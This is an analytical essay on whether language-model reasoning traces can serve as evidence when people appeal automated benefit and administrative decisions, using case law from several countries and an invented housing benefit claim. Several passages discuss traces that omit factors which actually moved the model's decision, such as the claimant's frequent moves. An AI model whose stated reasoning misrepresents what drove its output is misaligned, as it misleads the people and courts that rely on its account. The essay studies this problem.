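# Can a model's recorded reasoning serve as evidence when people appeal automated decisions?

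## Automated decisions, appeals and recorded reasoning

An automated decision is a decision about a person that a computer system makes, or largely determines, on behalf of a public body or company, such as a benefit refusal, tax assessment or visa refusal. People can challenge many of these decisions, and the challenge often depends on the reasons for the decision. Some of these systems are now language models, which are programs that take in and produce text. Many of these models write out a passage of reasoning before they answer, and a public body can sometimes store it. Its value as evidence in an appeal depends partly on how the models work and partly on the law.

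Much government automation is far simpler than a language model. *The application of public law values and principles in automated governance*, by the UK Supreme Court justice Sales (2025), uses "automated decision-making" to cover both fixed "if A, then B" rules and systems that learn patterns from data. An appellant who obtains a fixed rule can check it against her own facts. A language model contains no such rule, which is why its written reasoning attracts interest. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) reports that US federal agencies listed 3,611 uses of AI in their 2025 inventory, 445 of them "high-impact". Those totals cover AI of every kind and don't measure how many decisions come with written reasoning.

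Nevada has built a system close to the kind at issue here. Under the plan described in The Nevada Independent's *Nevada will use AI for unemployment appeals. Some lawmakers are skeptical* (March 2026), a referee holds a hearing on a disputed unemployment claim, and a Google tool then reviews the hearing material, checks Nevada law and drafts the ruling. The referee must sign the ruling before it is issued. The contract requires the tool to produce decisions that state workers judge correct nine times out of ten. In tests on old appeals, the tool sometimes cited the wrong Nevada law and missed some of the documents. The director of the department responsible said it had since fixed these faults. Officials estimate that drafting takes five minutes and the human check another 10 to 30. The state says in NASCIO's *NV Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that the assistant makes the application of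 the law more consistent and frees referees for analysis.

Arrangements like Nevada's depend on the official who approves the draft, and that official's review can be cursory. Will (2026), in *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts*, reports that an IT official at the US Department of Agriculture called keeping a human in the loop "untenable" after staff cuts. Officials at the US Department of Veterans Affairs say AI will not replace their claims processors, but Robles (2026), in *AI won’t replace human claims processors, VA officials say*, also reports that a member of Congress relayed staff complaints that the tools produce incorrect information. If an official signs whatever the model drafts, the model has largely determined the decision.

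### How a model produces a trace and then an answer

A language model starts from a prompt, which in a benefit case might contain instructions, the rules and the text of the application. The model calculates how likely each possible next token (a word or piece of a word) is, selects one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Models sold as "reasoning models" write out their working before the answer, and this working is called the reasoning trace or chain of thought. According to Anthropic's developer guide, *Thinking*, the model restates the question, tries approaches, checks intermediate results, abandons what does not work, and draws on all this for its answer. OpenAI says the reasoning can run from a few hundred tokens to tens of thousands.

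Users of earlier models had to prompt them to write out their reasoning. Ping, in *Iterative Reasoning, Arbitrary Results*, describes the main methods as putting a worked example in the prompt, adding a phrase such as "think step-by-step", or telling the model to split the problem into parts and solve the easiest first. Many current models write out their reasoning without being asked, and customers cannot turn this off on several of Anthropic's models. Even so, a model that sets its own depth of reasoning may skip this step on simple requests, which could easily include cases that end in a routine refusal. Those decisions would have no reasoning trace.

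Let *x* be the prompt, *z* the trace and *y* the answer. The model generates *z* from *x*, and then generates *y* from *x* and *z* together. Because the trace is part of the input to the answer, it can affect the outcome, whereas an explanation written afterwards cannot. But the model still has all of *x* when it generates *y*, so a detail in the application can influence the answer without appearing in *z*. The calculation behind each token is also numerical, and none of it is in words. Caputo argues that a model's reasons exist, "if anywhere", in activation patterns that people cannot currently interpret.

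### The trace, the summary, the later explanation and the letter

By the time a case reaches a tribunal, four different texts may each be treated as "the reasons" for the decision, and only one of them is the model's recorded reasoning.

The raw trace is the complete, unedited text the model generated on the way to its answer. The largest American providers do not normally give it to customers. Anthropic's service has no setting that returns it, and OpenAI does not expose it. A body that wants the raw trace can run an open-weight model, which anyone may download and operate. OpenAI publishes such models under the name gpt-oss, and its *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* explains how to extract the trace from their output.

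Providers offer a summary of the reasoning instead. Anthropic has a different model write it, and most of the company's recent models return no summary by default, only an empty field and an encrypted copy of the full reasoning. The customer can store that copy and send it back to continue the conversation, but only Anthropic's servers decrypt it. OpenAI supplies summaries to customers who opt in. A council that never changed the default settings would have no readable record of the reasoning, and would probably discover this only when somebody appealed.

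An official or the appellant's lawyer may instead ask the model later why it refused the claim. The reply is new text, and the model may produce it without access to the original trace. By default, OpenAI's models from before GPT-5.6 do not use their reasoning from earlier turns when they generate the next reply. Newer models do, if the earlier exchange is still available and the customer has not switched to a different model family. Appeals take months and providers replace models quickly, so the explanation may well come from a successor that has not processed the file before.

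The last of these texts is the letter, the only one that the person is sure to see. *Housing benefit reconsiderations and appeals*, a guide from the English housing charity Shelter, explains that the authority must notify everyone affected by a housing benefit decision, which can include a landlord. The letter may be brief. Newcastle-under-Lyme Borough Council's *Housing Benefit appeals* tells claimants who do not understand a decision that they can ask for an explanation, called a statement of reasons. This statement is the council's own account of its decision. An official might write it from memory, from the trace or from the letter, and a model might draft it.

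### Routes of challenge

A housing benefit claimant in England can ask the council to reconsider its decision or appeal straight away to the independent First-tier Tribunal. For most other British benefits, claimants must normally go through reconsideration before they can appeal, according to the Child Poverty Action Group (CPAG), a charity that publishes guidance. The basic time limit for an appeal is one month.

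The First-tier Tribunal hears a merits appeal and can replace the council's decision with any decision it thinks right, including one that leaves the claimant worse off. The trace plays a modest part here. If the dispute is about her income, payslips and bank statements will settle it, and the tribunal can work out the correct award without knowing what influenced the model's output. The trace can still show where to look for errors, for instance by revealing that the model counted one pension twice. A further challenge, to the Upper Tribunal, is more limited because it requires permission and an error of law, according to Cumberland Council's *Appeal a Housing Benefit or Council Tax Reduction decision*.

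In judicial review, a court examines whether the decision was lawful. This matters most where the law provides no appeal on the merits. On Sales's summary of English law, the court asks whether the process went wrong, whether the body exceeded its legal powers, and whether the decision fell outside the range of reasonable responses, with proportionality as a further test in some cases. It does not generally decide whether the claimant ought to have the benefit. US federal courts must set aside agency action that is arbitrary or capricious, and findings in individual cases that lack substantial evidence. Under tests like these, how the body reached its decision is itself in dispute, so a record of its reasoning becomes much more valuable. English law also imposes a duty of candour, which requires public bodies to give the court the relevant material on how they decided. Sales doubts that this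 will always work for automated systems, because an audit trail helps only if officials can understand it, and Sales thinks that with many such systems they cannot.

The stage at which the model is used also matters. In Nevada it drafts the ruling on the appeal itself, so there may be no later hearing where someone weighs the facts again. Pasquale (2025), in *Reason-Giving Without Reasoners*, relays experts' warning that a Nevada district court "cannot substitute its own judgment" for the referee's. If the referee signs a ruling without noticing a factual mistake, the mistake could then survive review.

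### An invented case

The following case is invented. Ms Doyle is seventy, lives alone in a rented flat in an English town, and applies to her council for housing benefit. The council runs an open-weight language model on its own computers and stores everything the model generates. It refuses her claim. The file holds six items:

- her application, which lists two pensions, her savings, her rent and the four addresses she has had in three years;
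- the prompt, which contains the council's instructions, a digest of the housing benefit rules and the text of the application;
- the trace, in which the model adds up her pensions, compares the total with the level at which entitlement ends, and concludes that her income is too high;
- the model's answer, a recommendation to refuse on the ground of income;
- an official's approval, consisting of a name, a time and no comment;
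- the refusal letter, which gives the ground in one sentence: her income is too high.

The agreement between the trace, the answer and the letter is weaker evidence of why Ms Doyle lost than her adviser might think, because the three are not independent. The answer followed from a text that already contained the trace, and whoever prepared the letter worked from the answer. If her frequent moves, which have no bearing on entitlement, had tilted the model towards refusal, the file could look exactly the same. Her adviser also can't tell from the approval whether the official checked the sum or just clicked.

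### The argument in five premises

For the trace to serve as evidence of why Ms Doyle lost, five things have to be true:

1. The model produced the trace in the course of reaching the decision.
2. The trace is an accurate account of what moved the decision.
3. The law asks the deciding body for an account of that kind.
4. A court or tribunal can receive the trace and give it weight.
5. The appellant can obtain it.

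Ping comes closest to making this argument in print, discussing whether step-by-step prompting could help US agencies meet their duty to explain their decisions. Ping requires a government model to use the evidence accurately, explain its results in enough detail for someone else to reproduce them, and give explanations that match the process it actually followed. The last requirement matters because American courts generally reject justifications that an agency constructs afterwards. Ping is doubtful, considering the method to be in its infancy, and does not discuss the rules of evidence or how a claimant would obtain the text of the model's reasoning.

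Premises 1 and 2 are mainly about machines. Logs and timestamps can establish that the trace came before the answer, but its accuracy is much harder to establish. Researchers have found traces that leave out factors that influenced the model's answer. *Argumentation for Explainable and Globally Contestable Decision Support with LLMs* (2026) starts from this finding and proposes a different method. Caputo points out that human officials can also give reasons that were not their real ones. But premise 1 also raises a legal question, because in Ms Doyle's case the decision with legal force may be the official's approval, and the model produced its trace before the official had looked at anything.

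Premises 3 and 4 are about law, so experiments on a model cannot settle them. *Reasoned A(I)dministration* treats the duty to give reasons as a pillar of EU administrative law, one of several controls that developed around human decision-makers. Scholars disagree about how far a model can fulfil this duty. *Potentials and challenges of large language models* sets out circumstances in which an administration may rely on model-generated reasons, with human oversight as an important safeguard. Pasquale argues that in many cases a human must do the reasoning as well as sign it. The law of evidence separately determines whether a tribunal may read the trace at all.

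Premise 5 depends on both the disclosure rules and the council's records. The rules determine what Ms Doyle may demand, but the council can hand over only what it has. Her council kept the raw trace because it ran the model itself. If it had rented a model from Anthropic or OpenAI, it could have given her at most a summary and an encrypted file that nobody at the council could open.

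## What the law asks of a statement of reasons

The duty to give reasons legally requires a deciding body to tell the person affected why it made its decision. The third premise in Ms Doyle's case depends on this duty, because the trace is useful as a record of reasons only if the law requires the body to state what led to its decision.

English law imposes no general duty to give reasons. Sales (2025) explains in *AI and Public Law* that a statute may create one, courts usually imply one where a decision is judicial in character, and fairness sometimes requires one in other cases. *Looking for reason in administrative decisions*, by the law firm Moulis Legal, describes a similar position in Australia, where the duty normally comes from legislation. EU law does impose a general duty, and data-protection law adds a separate right to an explanation of some automated decisions. Some decisions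 need very little explanation under any system. Pasquale's example is a driver whom a camera has filmed passing a red light.

### What reasons are for

A recent British case shows why courts care about reasons. Immigration officers found a man working in a Middlesbrough restaurant after his permission to stay in the country had expired, and the Home Office imposed a £15,000 penalty on the restaurant. In the notice, officials listed every statutory ground on which a worker can lack the right to work, without specifying which one applied. The restaurant's solicitor asked for evidence and received none. After the restaurant appealed, officials named one ground, filed evidence that supported a different one, and then said that both applied.

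In *Akbars Restaurant (Middlesborough) Limited v Secretary of State* (2026), the UK Supreme Court held the notice invalid. An employer has to know the ground in order to decide whether to appeal and what evidence to bring, and should not have to start an appeal to find out. The court added that giving reasons disciplines the state and guards against capricious use of its powers.

Reasons also help the reviewing court, which otherwise has little to examine. *Reasoned A(I)dministration* treats this as one of the two aims of the EU duty to give reasons, the other being to help individuals challenge decisions. Sarid and Ben-Zvi, in *Machine Learning and the Re-Enchantment of the Administrative State*, add the moral argument that giving adequate reasons is part of respecting a person's agency. On that view, Ms Doyle is owed reasons even if she never appeals.

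A stored trace could help with most of this. It does less to discipline the decision-maker, because that discipline comes from having to think the case through. An official who approves a refusal with one click has not done that, however careful the model's text looks.

### English law

The usual starting point for judging whether reasons are adequate is *South Bucks District Council and another v. Porter* (2004), decided by the House of Lords, then the UK's highest court. Mrs Porter, a 62-year-old Romany woman in serious ill health, lived in a mobile home on protected Green Belt land without planning permission. A planning inspector allowed her to stay because of her health, her Romany status and the lack of another site. The Court of Appeal quashed the decision and called for "a much fuller analysis". The Lords disagreed and restored the inspector's decision.

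Lord Brown's summary of the law has been influential well beyond that dispute. Reasons must be intelligible and adequate. They must enable the reader to understand why the decider reached the result and what the decider concluded on the main disputed issues, including how any issue of law or fact was resolved. They may be brief and may leave out minor points, but they must not create a substantial doubt about whether the decider made a legal error. In planning cases the challenger must also show that the defective reasons caused her real prejudice. The inspector's letter easily met the standard because there was "no mystery as to what moved the inspector". Cobbe's *Administrative law and the machines of government* (2019) cites Lord Brown's summary in a study of how courts might review automated decisions across the public sector.

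The amount of detail that reasons must give depends on the case. The Privy Council, the London court that hears final appeals from some Commonwealth countries, considered this in *Yonggao Pan v Minister of National Security (Trinidad and Tobago)* (2024), where Lady Simler held that there is "no uniform standard". The minister had ordered Mr Pan's deportation on a standard form that did little more than set out provisions of the Immigration Act. This was enough because the main grounds were that he had been in prison and had outstayed his permit, and he knew whether each of those was true.

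Ms Doyle's letter gives a single ground, so it avoids the fault in the restaurant's penalty notice. But "her income is too high" is harder to check than "you have been in prison". She knows what she receives, but not which pension figures the council used or what limit it applied. If she disputes one of those figures, she can't tell from the letter how the council resolved the point, and an English court could well find the letter inadequate. The trace would supply most of the missing information, because it contains the sum and the comparison with the limit.

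The Privy Council also thought that courts should judge voluntary reasons by the same standards as reasons given under a duty. If Ms Doyle's council sent her the trace as its statement of reasons, it could not excuse a muddled text by saying it had no duty to give reasons.

### The European Union, the United States and Australia

Article 296 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union and Article 41 of the Charter of Fundamental Rights require the EU's own institutions and bodies to give reasons for their decisions. Neither applies to Ms Doyle's council, but the test is still a useful comparison. Brandes (2026), in *Record Sufficiency*, quotes the Court of Justice's requirement that reasons "disclose in a clear and unequivocal fashion the reasoning followed by the institution". Failure to meet this requirement is a procedural defect, separate from whether the decision was lawful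 in substance. The letter is clear about the result but discloses almost no reasoning. The trace discloses much more, provided that it keeps to one line of reasoning.

American law requires reasoned decision-making. In the leading case, *State Farm*, the Supreme Court required an agency to explain its action satisfactorily, with a "rational connection between the facts found and the choice made" (quoted by Pasquale). The letter states the choice and a conclusion about income, but gives no facts from which anyone could reach that conclusion. The trace supplies those facts. However, Pasquale takes the court's use of the word "articulate" to imply thinking as well as producing a rationale. On that reading, a trace that no official has thought through would not meet the requirement, even if every figure in it were correct.

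Organisations that issue reasons in bulk often omit the link between the facts and the rule. Brandes examined 25 statements in which online platforms gave their reasons for restricting content or accounts, as an EU statute requires. Of these, 18 had no free text explaining why the item fell under the rule, or 24 on a stricter reading. The sample is small, and a language model coded the statements, though Brandes checked its coding. Still, a model that routinely explained how the rule applied to the facts would improve on statements like these.

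Australia has the most specific test of the four. When a statute requires written reasons, section 25D of the Acts Interpretation Act (Australian Government, 2024) requires the document to "set out the findings on material questions of fact" and refer to the evidence for them. A person entitled to challenge a decision in the federal courts under the main judicial review statute can request such a statement, according to *Public Law Essentials*, a guide from the Australian law firm Clayton Utz.

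Ms Doyle's letter would fail on both counts. Her trace contains findings about her pensions, but it would also have to identify their source, such as a particular entry on the application form. A model can easily leave the source out, because it can use a figure copied from the prompt in a calculation without noting where the figure came from. She might still lose despite this omission. Moulis Legal think the key question is how a deficiency in the reasons points to a legal error in the decision.

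### Explaining how and justifying why

An explanation describes how an outcome came about, while a justification gives reasons why it should stand. Brandes finds this distinction in Cobbe's work on English law, which separates how a decision was made from why. Brandes also cites the computer scientists Henin and Le Métayer, who argue that explanations and justifications differ in kind and that explainability alone does not make a system legitimate. Its decisions must also be open to justification and challenge.

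If an engineer showed that Ms Doyle's four addresses had made the model more likely to recommend refusal, that would help to explain the refusal, but not to justify it. A lawyer could justify the refusal by showing that her pensions exceed the legal limit, even if the model had never compared the two figures.

The law requires the deciding body to give grounds that could justify its decision and on which it actually relied. In the restaurant case, the UK Supreme Court read the statute as requiring the minister to "explain her thought process in coming to that view". Sales cites an earlier ruling that a Home Secretary who sets a prison term must show "how his mind is working". The EU formula also refers to the reasoning that the institution "followed". Courts are wary of grounds that appear only later.

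Premise 3 is therefore largely true. The law requires the operative grounds, stated in words. It does not require an account of the numerical process inside the model, just as it never required an account of the activity in an inspector's brain. A trace is at least the right kind of document, but it is still an open question whether the model's grounds count as the council's and whether the trace reports them accurately.

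Brandes separates the adequacy of a record (whether it is specific enough to use) from its fidelity (whether it is true) and from the merits of the decision. A reader can judge adequacy from the text, but needs evidence from outside it to judge fidelity. A false record passed every automated check that Brandes devised.

### A fluent trace and a faithful one

A trace can have either adequacy or fidelity without the other. Suppose that one pension figure on Ms Doyle's form is ambiguous, that only the higher reading puts her over the limit, and that her frequent moves made the model more likely to choose that reading. The model might have produced either of the following traces.

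The first trace is four sentences long. It lists both pensions, cites the entries on the form, gives the total and the limit, and concludes that she is not entitled. It uses the higher figure as though the form were unambiguous, and it doesn't mention her addresses. Its content could satisfy all four tests, because it sets out findings, evidence and a rational connection to the result, and it is clear. However, nobody could tell from reading it that it is unfaithful.

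In an earlier planning case, which the House of Lords quoted in Mrs Porter's appeal, Lord Bridge did not want the duty to give reasons to become a test of officials' "skill in draftsmanship rather than the substance of their reasoning". A human official needs some effort to write a coherent account, and a weak case may show in the result. A language model can produce a coherent account very easily, so fluency is poor evidence that the decision was sound.

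The second trace is six thousand words long. It covers both readings of the pension figure, whether Ms Doyle's savings rule her out, a recalculation, and the possibility that someone who moves so often filled in the form carelessly, then returns to income. It includes everything that influenced the answer, but it is a poor statement of reasons because she could not tell whether she lost because of her income, her savings or doubts about her form. The restaurant's notice had a similar fault. An English court would ask whether the text leaves "genuine as opposed to forensic doubt" about what the council decided and why. An EU court would be unlikely to call it unequivocal.

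There is no agreed amount of reasoning that would avoid both failings, and even judges have struggled with this in their own judgments. *Court / Tribunal duty to give adequate reasons for decision (Collatory Case)*, a note from the barristers' chambers 33 Bedford Row, quotes Lord Phillips's observation that one ruling had inspired a "cottage industry" of attempts to appeal over inadequate reasons. He attributed this to uncertainty about how much of the chain of reasoning a judgment should contain.

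Ms Doyle's adviser would much rather have the second trace. English law requires a decision-maker to take account of relevant considerations and ignore irrelevant ones, and the remark about her moves suggests that the model did not. A council employee who turned those six thousand words into a good letter would state the income ground and probably drop the remark. That would make the letter a better statement of reasons than the trace but worse evidence of how the decision was made, so an appellant has good reason to ask for the trace even when the letter is adequate.

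### Reasons for the system as well as the case

It may also be fairer to compare the model with the policies that agencies already use than with a single official. Public bodies have always handled large numbers of cases through rules, internal procedures and guidance, which sacrifice some individual attention for consistency and speed. An algorithm that processes every claim does much the same job. If it resembles a policy, an ideal official who weighs each file afresh is too high a standard. The agency would then owe reasons for both the design of the system and the result in each case. In American law, this argument implies that at least some algorithms should survive review for arbitrariness.

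For Ms Doyle's council, system-level reasons would cover why it chose this model, how it tested the model and what it put in the prompt. The prompt matters most because its digest of the housing benefit rules works as a policy. If the digest misstates the income limit, the model may wrongly refuse many claimants and produce a tidy trace for each refusal. System-level reasons could also address bias, which is nearly invisible in one file. Sales warns that bias in an opaque system may be very hard to detect until the system has made enough decisions for patterns to emerge. To rule out an effect from frequent moves, the council would need outcome figures for claimants with several recent addresses.

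The comparison with policies has limits, because a language model contains no written rule for a claimant to contest. Sarid and Ben-Zvi worry that routine use of inscrutable algorithms will gradually shrink the part of public life that people can explain. Even if the council showed that its model is right in nearly every case, Ms Doyle would still need to know which pension figure it used in hers.

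## Reasons given at the time and reasons given afterwards

Once Ms Doyle appeals, her council has a motive to improve on its one-sentence letter. An official could sign a statement that sets out the pension calculation, or the council's lawyers could find a better ground for refusing her than income. Courts reject or distrust many such after-the-fact reasons. A trace stored before the refusal is attractive as evidence because it seems to avoid this objection. But courts seldom ask whether the reasons a body gave at the time were its real ones, which limits how much the trace can help either side.

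### The American rule

The rule comes from the US Supreme Court's *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Chenery Corporation* (1943). The managers of a utility holding company bought 12,407 of its preferred shares while the Commission was considering plans to reorganise the company. The Commission found no fraud and accepted that they had paid a fair price. But it approved the plan only on terms that gave the managers what they had paid plus 4 per cent interest, while other preferred shareholders received stock in the new company. The reason it gave was that earlier court decisions barred people in positions of trust from making such purchases.

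The Court found that those decisions did not do this. The Commission then argued that its long experience of reorganisations justified a strict rule anyway. Perhaps it did, but the Commission had not relied on that experience when it made the order. The Court would judge the order only on the grounds "upon which the record discloses that its action was based". An appeal court can uphold a lower court's correct result despite a wrong reason, because it could have reached the result itself. But Congress had given this policy judgment to the Commission alone, so a court that supplied the missing judgment would be doing the Commission's job.

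The US Supreme Court's *Citizens to Preserve Overton Park v. Volpe* (1971) extended the point to officials' sworn statements. The Secretary of Transportation had approved a six-lane highway through a Memphis park without explaining why no other route was suitable. The government filed affidavits written for the lawsuit, and the lower courts relied on them. The Supreme Court sent the case back for review on the full administrative record from the time of the Secretary's decision. If that record did not explain the decision, the judge could require the officials involved to testify.

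The US Supreme Court gave the modern statement of the rule in *Department of Homeland Security v. Regents of the University of California* (2020). In 2017 the department ended a programme that protected some 700,000 people who had come to the country as children. The acting secretary's only stated reason was that the programme was unlawful. Nine months later her successor issued a memorandum that added doubts about the programme's legality and several policy reasons. The Court refused to consider the additions. An agency whose explanation fails can elaborate on its original reason or make a new decision with new reasons, but it cannot add new reasons to the old decision.

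The government called this a useless formality. Chief Justice Roberts replied that the rule keeps agencies accountable, gives people confidence that the reasons are more than convenient positions for litigation, and means the parties don't have to "chase a moving target". Justice Kavanaugh thought the rule restricted only what lawyers may argue, and the Federalist Society notes that he would have accepted the later memorandum. The majority objected to "the timing, not the speaker". On that view, a justification that a model composes after the decision is no better than one from a lawyer or a minister.

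Some critics consider the rule too strict. Justice Black, dissenting in *Chenery*, complained that the Commission had full power to do what it did and that the Court was sending the case back for a change of wording. The Commission refused the managers again, and in 1947 the US Supreme Court sided with the Commission. *Chenery Unmasked* argues that late reasons are sometimes sensible, that courts already evade the rule, and that judges should replace it with a flexible test of reasonableness. Judges can do so only if the Constitution does not require the rule, and *The Constitutional Foundations of Chenery* argues that the rule rests on more than distrust of agency lawyers.

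Under a flexible test, stored traces could also support reasons given afterwards. Suppose an official testified months after a refusal that the council had relied on the higher of two pension figures. If a trace from the day of the refusal contained the same figure, it would be harder to accuse the official of inventing the explanation.

### England and the European Union

English courts already have some flexibility to accept evidence of reasons given after a decision. In *Regina v Westminster City Council Ex Parte Ermakov*, decided by the Court of Appeal in 1995, a man who had moved from Greece applied for emergency housing. The council wrote to Greece to check his account, received no reply, and refused him on the ground that he had made himself homeless intentionally. It later claimed in an affidavit that the true reason was that he had accommodation available in Greece. The court would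 not let the council change its ground. Late evidence should generally provide "elucidation not fundamental alteration, confirmation not contradiction". It may clarify reasons and, exceptionally, correct or add to them, for instance where a typist has left out a word.

The council in that case offered what it said were its real reasons, but the court held it to the reasons in its letter. The rule is therefore an imperfect way to find out why a decision was made, because it sometimes excludes the true reasons in order to make public bodies state them properly the first time.

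Two cases summarised by CASCAIDr, an advice organisation for adult social care, show how small the difference can be between a later explanation that a court accepts and one that it rejects. CASCAIDr's *Islington London Borough Council ex parte Bibi* (2017) describes an affidavit that the council said only clarified its reasons. The court rejected it because it added materially to them. CASCAIDr's *Northamptonshire County Council, ex parte W* (2017) reports that the court admitted a late affidavit but would not promise to do so in every case, even where it was confident that the reasons were the original ones.

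In *Nash v Chelsea College of Art and Design*, a High Court case from 2001, a college had heard a student's appeal about her marks but gave its reasons only months later. The judge listed factors for deciding whether to accept late reasons, including whether they are consistent with any earlier ones, whether there is a real risk that somebody composed them to support the result, and how long they took to appear. Courts should be especially careful with reasons given after proceedings have begun, and more tolerant of those given in correspondence where both sides are trying to clarify the decision. A stored trace could help a council answer the concern that its reasons were composed later, provided that the council can prove when the trace was recorded.

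EU law applies a similar rule to the EU's own institutions. In *Michel v Parliament* (1981), a staff case, the Court of Justice held that an institution must in principle give its reasons with the decision, and that it cannot make up for a failure to do so by revealing them in court.

These limits matter most in judicial review, and much less before the First-tier Tribunal, which can remake the decision. Even in judicial review, she may not get a remedy if the council's reasons were bad. The court in *Ermakov* thought it should very rarely refuse a remedy on the basis of late reasons, but since 2015 a statute has generally required English courts to refuse one if the outcome would very probably have been much the same anyway. The council could rely on that statute if her pensions clearly exceed the limit.

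### Why courts seldom look behind the stated reasons

American courts that insist on the original reasons for a decision rarely check whether those were the real ones. In *United States v. Morgan* (1941), a dispute about charges at the Kansas City stockyards, the trial court had let the stockyard businesses question the Secretary of Agriculture at length about how he had studied the record and consulted his staff. They emphasized a subordinate's memorandum that he had disregarded. The US Supreme Court held that this examination should never have taken place. It reasoned that a judge cannot be questioned in this way about a judgment, and that the administrative process deserved the same respect.

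It is unclear how far this reasoning protects a trace. A court can read a stored file without making an official testify. But the Court also said that it was not its task to "penetrate the precise course of the Secretary's reasoning", and an agency could cite that remark to argue that a court should not study a trace either.

The rules on the administrative record reinforce this reluctance. Currey (2024), in *Rationalizing the Administrative Record for Equitable Constitutional Claims*, describes a strong presumption that courts will consider only the documents an agency submits as its record. Currey finds this reasonable in ordinary cases but shows that it can defeat constitutional claims that depend on intent, because an agency with a discriminatory purpose may file a record containing only neutral reasons. Courts disagree on whether such claimants can demand more. Someone who suspected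 that a model had refused her because of her nationality would face the same problem if the record held only the refusal letter.

The exception is pretext, where a stated reason conceals the real one. In the US Supreme Court's *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the Secretary of Commerce said he had decided to add a citizenship question to the census because the Justice Department had requested the data to enforce the Voting Rights Act. Internal documents showed that he had begun work on the question about a week after taking office, with no sign that he had the Act in mind. His policy director, who saw it as his job to "find the best rationale", tried unsuccessfully to get two other offices to request the data. The Secretary eventually contacted the Attorney General himself, and the Justice Department's letter drew heavily on material from the Secretary's own staff. The Court concluded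 that the stated reason "seems to have been contrived" and sent the decision back.

The exception is narrow. A court will allow an inquiry into officials' thinking only after a "strong showing of bad faith or improper behavior", and it may not reject a stated reason simply because the agency might also have had unstated ones. Justice Thomas, dissenting on this point, objected that the Court had never before struck down an agency's action solely because it doubted the sincerity of an otherwise adequate reason, and he feared endless disputes about motive.

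The Regulatory Review's *AI as ‘Arbitrary’ Intelligence* compares a model's unreliable explanation of itself with pretext, since both involve a gap between the stated and the actual reason. The comparison is useful but would not help Ms Doyle much in an American court. Suppose that her income and her four addresses both pushed the model towards refusal, but the trace mentions only her income. Income is then a real reason, and the existence of a second, unstated reason is not normally enough for a pretext claim. Pretext also usually involves somebody who knows the real reason and hides it, whereas her council may not know that her addresses mattered. The English rule against irrelevant considerations suits her better because it does not require bad faith, though she would still have to prove that the addresses affected the decision.

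### Must the explanation match the process?

Ping takes a stricter view of what American law requires when an agency uses a model. Set out in steps, with one that Ping leaves implicit, the argument is:

1. Courts must set aside agency action that is arbitrary, and an agency that fails to explain its decision adequately acts arbitrarily. This applies to decisions on individual claims as well as to general rules.
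2. Under *Chenery*, an agency generally cannot defend its decision with reasons that it constructed afterwards.
3. If a model's explanation does not match the process it followed, the explanation is a reason of that kind. (This is the implicit step.)
4. An agency that relies on a model therefore needs explanations that describe the steps the model actually took.
5. Step-by-step prompting does not reliably produce such explanations, so courts are more likely to find decisions based on it arbitrary.

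Ping supports the last step with studies of earlier prompting methods. Some models began with sound reasoning but departed from it near the end. Others chose badly when they had several valid lines of reasoning to follow. The method also raised models' confidence at each stage, which made invented content harder to detect. People also tend to trust a plausible explanation from a machine.

Ping's argument is weakest at its implicit step. *Chenery* restricts when a reason may be given, so a trace produced before the answer is in time even if it omits something that mattered. Roberts summarized the rule in *Regents* as requiring an agency to defend its action on "the reasons it gave when it acted", and an agency can give a reason other than its real one. Ping's conclusion fits the rule's purpose better than its wording. The majority in the census case said that the duty to explain exists to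 secure "genuine justifications", and a fluent but unfaithful trace would frustrate that aim even if it was produced in time. The argument is therefore stronger as a case for what courts ought to require than as a prediction of what they will do.

*Do Large Language Models Dream of the Administrative Procedure Act?*, by Jones and Ünel, makes a quite different forecast. The Administrative Procedure Act, which governs review of US federal agencies, does not forbid them to use computational tools. Jones and Ünel think a court is unlikely to examine how AI contributed to a new rule that is well supported, responds to the significant public comments and is coherently explained, unless something outside the text suggests that the agency relied on AI too heavily. A rule that ignores important evidence will fail whether or not AI was involved. Jones and Ünel accept that staff might be unable to confirm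 that a model's justification reflects how it reached its output. They also warn that news of AI use could lead a judge who already doubts the agency's reasons to rule against it.

Jones and Ünel's forecast seems the more likely one under current law, but it concerns rulemaking, in which an agency publishes a long explanation and well-funded opponents look for gaps in it. A benefits office that refuses thousands of claims a month writes nothing comparable for each one, and few claimants have lawyers.

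Taking reasons at face value also works best when a court can test them without knowing where they came from. Ms Doyle's case is mostly of this type, because a court can check whether her pensions exceed the limit. Ping's requirement has more force where the law leaves a judgment to the decision-maker, such as whether an asylum seeker is credible, and the model supplied both the judgment and the reasons. Two opposite answers might then be lawful on the same file. If the court cannot say which is right, it can only ask whether the decision-maker reached its answer properly, and an unfaithful trace would mislead it on that question. The requirement has still more force if the trace contradicts the letter, because the court then has the outside ground for suspicion that Jones and Ünel allow for.

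Orbea and Froude, in *Determining the Reasonableness of Regulating with AI*, offer a way to sort cases between these positions. They would have courts review AI use more closely where Congress left the agency broad value judgments, where the AI did substantive drafting or analysis, and where the subject affects people's rights or safety. They also write about regulation, but the factors apply to individual decisions too. Housing benefit's detailed rules favour a light review, but the model's role in recommending the refusal and the benefit's importance to a seventy-year-old tenant favour a closer one.

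### Four texts in order of time

Suppose the council ran the model on Ms Doyle's file on 3 March. An official approved the refusal that afternoon, and the letter went out the next day. She appealed at the end of the month. In June the council's lawyers asked the model to explain the refusal. In September they ran her file through it again and stored the new trace.

The March trace is the earliest of the four texts, and no court could call it an after-the-fact reason. But it is not the reason the council gave, and whether the official adopted it is a separate question. In England, the council could best use it to elucidate the letter, since it contains the sum behind "her income is too high". If the trace also contained a remark about how often Ms Doyle moves, the council could not present that remark as elucidation. Ms Doyle could rely on the remark, because *Ermakov* restricts a body that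 defends its decision with new reasons, and she would be using an old document to attack the decision. In an American court, either side would first have to show that the trace belonged in the administrative record. That would be easier if the official had it on screen on 3 March than if it was stored unread on a server.

The letter came a day after the decision, but it is the council's official account, and a court would start with it. The judge insisted on this approach in *Ioannou v Secretary of State for Communities and Local Government* (2014), where a planning inspector had supplied a witness statement to explain his decision. The judge warned against a "backdoor second decision letter". Even if such a statement were admissible, a court would have to interpret the letter without it before deciding whether the statement clarified or contradicted the letter.

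The June explanation would fare badly under every rule described above. The side that needed it produced it after the appeal, and it may contain grounds that nobody considered in March. It is also weaker than a late statement from an official, who may remember the case. Without the original trace, the model's reply is more like a lawyer's argument than a witness's recollection. If the lawyers gave the model the trace, the reply paraphrases a document that the court could read itself.

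The September trace records how the model reached its September answer, not its reasons for the March decision six months earlier. It can be mistaken for a record of those reasons because it has the same format as the original, comes from the same model and precedes an answer. It might show how the model tends to treat files like hers, much as an experiment would. A council could also run the file twenty times and submit the tidiest trace, so a court would need to know how many times the council ran it and what happened to the other results.

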